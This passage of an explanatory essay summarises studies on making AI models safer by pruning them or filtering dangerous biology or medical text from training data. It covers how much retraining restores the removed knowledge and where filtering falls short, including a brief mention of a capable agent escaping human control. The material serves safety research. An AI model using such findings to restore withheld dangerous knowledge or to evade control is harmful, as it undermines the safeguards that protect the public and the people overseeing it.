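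They also tried to turn a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, into a specialist in Python code. For a given size and amount of training data, removing parts of the model and then retraining it worked better than training from scratch or distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. But after the retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so there was apparently no neat set of Python neurons to keep. Michaud and colleagues didn't test whether the smaller models had lost their other skills, so the experiment shows an efficient way to make a specialist but doesn't establish that the specialist is safe.

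How far this approach can go depends on where a model's generality comes from. If it comes from many separate skills, developers should in principle be able to transfer only the medical ones to a small model. If it comes from one unified algorithm, Michaud and colleagues point out that it could be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one. These two possibilities closely resemble Epoch AI's "contingent" and "deep" worlds, which benchmark scores can't tell apart.

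### Taking one field out of the training data

Developers who want to withhold knowledge from a model can remove a field's text before training. Removing it is also one of the cleanest available tests of the thesis. It would make little difference if a strong general learner could work out the field's content from the rest of its training data, but it would make the model worse at everything if the field's text were an important source of general capability.

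In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could be misused. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed 8% to 9% of documents. In a milder version, a second program rechecked some of the flagged documents to keep harmless biology in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

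Measuring what the models no longer knew was difficult. The standard test has four options per question, so guessing should earn 25%, but always choosing the longest answer earns 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other school and university subjects, common sense and reading.

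*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medicine from models' training data. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous abilities because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have them. They removed individual words and phrases as well as whole documents, since a medical sentence can turn up in an article about something else. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams. One filtered model generated text describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Filtering slightly lowered the largest models' performance in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities.

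The best filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with an estimated 1/7,000 of the computation. The computation needed for efficient training grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 20 million parameters.

The newest of these studies, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), also removed medical documents, but periodically trained the model to predict some of them less well. The table shows how each method changed a model with about a billion parameters. The figures measure how low a probability the model assigned to the correct answer, compared with an unfiltered model, so higher numbers mean a greater loss of skill.

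| Method | General questions | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Removing medical words and phrases | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

Either kind of removal alone damaged biology about a third as much as medicine. Fields evidently share knowledge with their neighbours, so a developer can't remove one without some damage to the others. Suppression reduced biology's share of the damage to about a seventh.

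Glarou and Jaggi also measured how much medical text it took to undo the filtering. When the filtering only removed medical documents, the model needed just 100,000 tokens or so, about one book, to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did. That is too little text to teach medicine, so the model may mainly have learned how medical articles are written. Suppression raised the amount needed about 20-fold. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still did poorly on questions about the removed subject after far more retraining, which is better evidence that missing knowledge is hard to replace.

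All three studies support the idea that domain knowledge is largely separate from general capability, and that a model can't easily do without it. But they tested what models know, not whether they can do a professional's job, and the models were tiny by current standards. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew, which is encouraging, but larger filtered models still improved at medicine. A frontier model that can reason for hours might reconstruct much more of a missing field from related ones.

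### One thesis with opposite effects

The invented equation for performance shows why the thesis affects the two strategies differently. Ignoring the procedural, tacit and local remainder, a system with 0.9 for both general capability and knowledge scores 85.5. If its developer cuts general capability to 0.5 to make it safer, the score falls to 59.5, and the system gets worse at the work customers want. If the developer instead cuts its knowledge of one dangerous field to 0.1, its score in that field falls to 25.5 and its other work hardly suffers.

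Withholding knowledge therefore works best against abilities that depend on facts. Hacking seems to depend much less on facts. Anthropic didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. A developer could hardly remove that skill by deleting security texts from the training data, and deleting the code as well would ruin the product.

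Filtering also doesn't make a model better behaved. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. For the same reason, filtering would do little to stop a capable agent from escaping human control, which is Aguirre's main worry.

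The protection is also incomplete because a filtered model can still use knowledge that someone supplies in its context. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit in this for models that run only on a company's own servers, because the company could keep sensitive biology in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts. A vaccine researcher would then get an expert assistant, while other users would get the same general model without the dangerous knowledge.

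The case for filtering is probably strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. The Singapore AI Safety Institute estimates that these models are three to 12 months behind the best closed models, and warns that developers can't protect them with the safeguards that closed models have. Competition is less of an obstacle to filtering than to single-domain systems, because a developer who filters out one small field loses very little capability in other fields. Developers that sell to drug companies and biology laboratories are an exception, because those customers would notice the damage to neighbouring fields.
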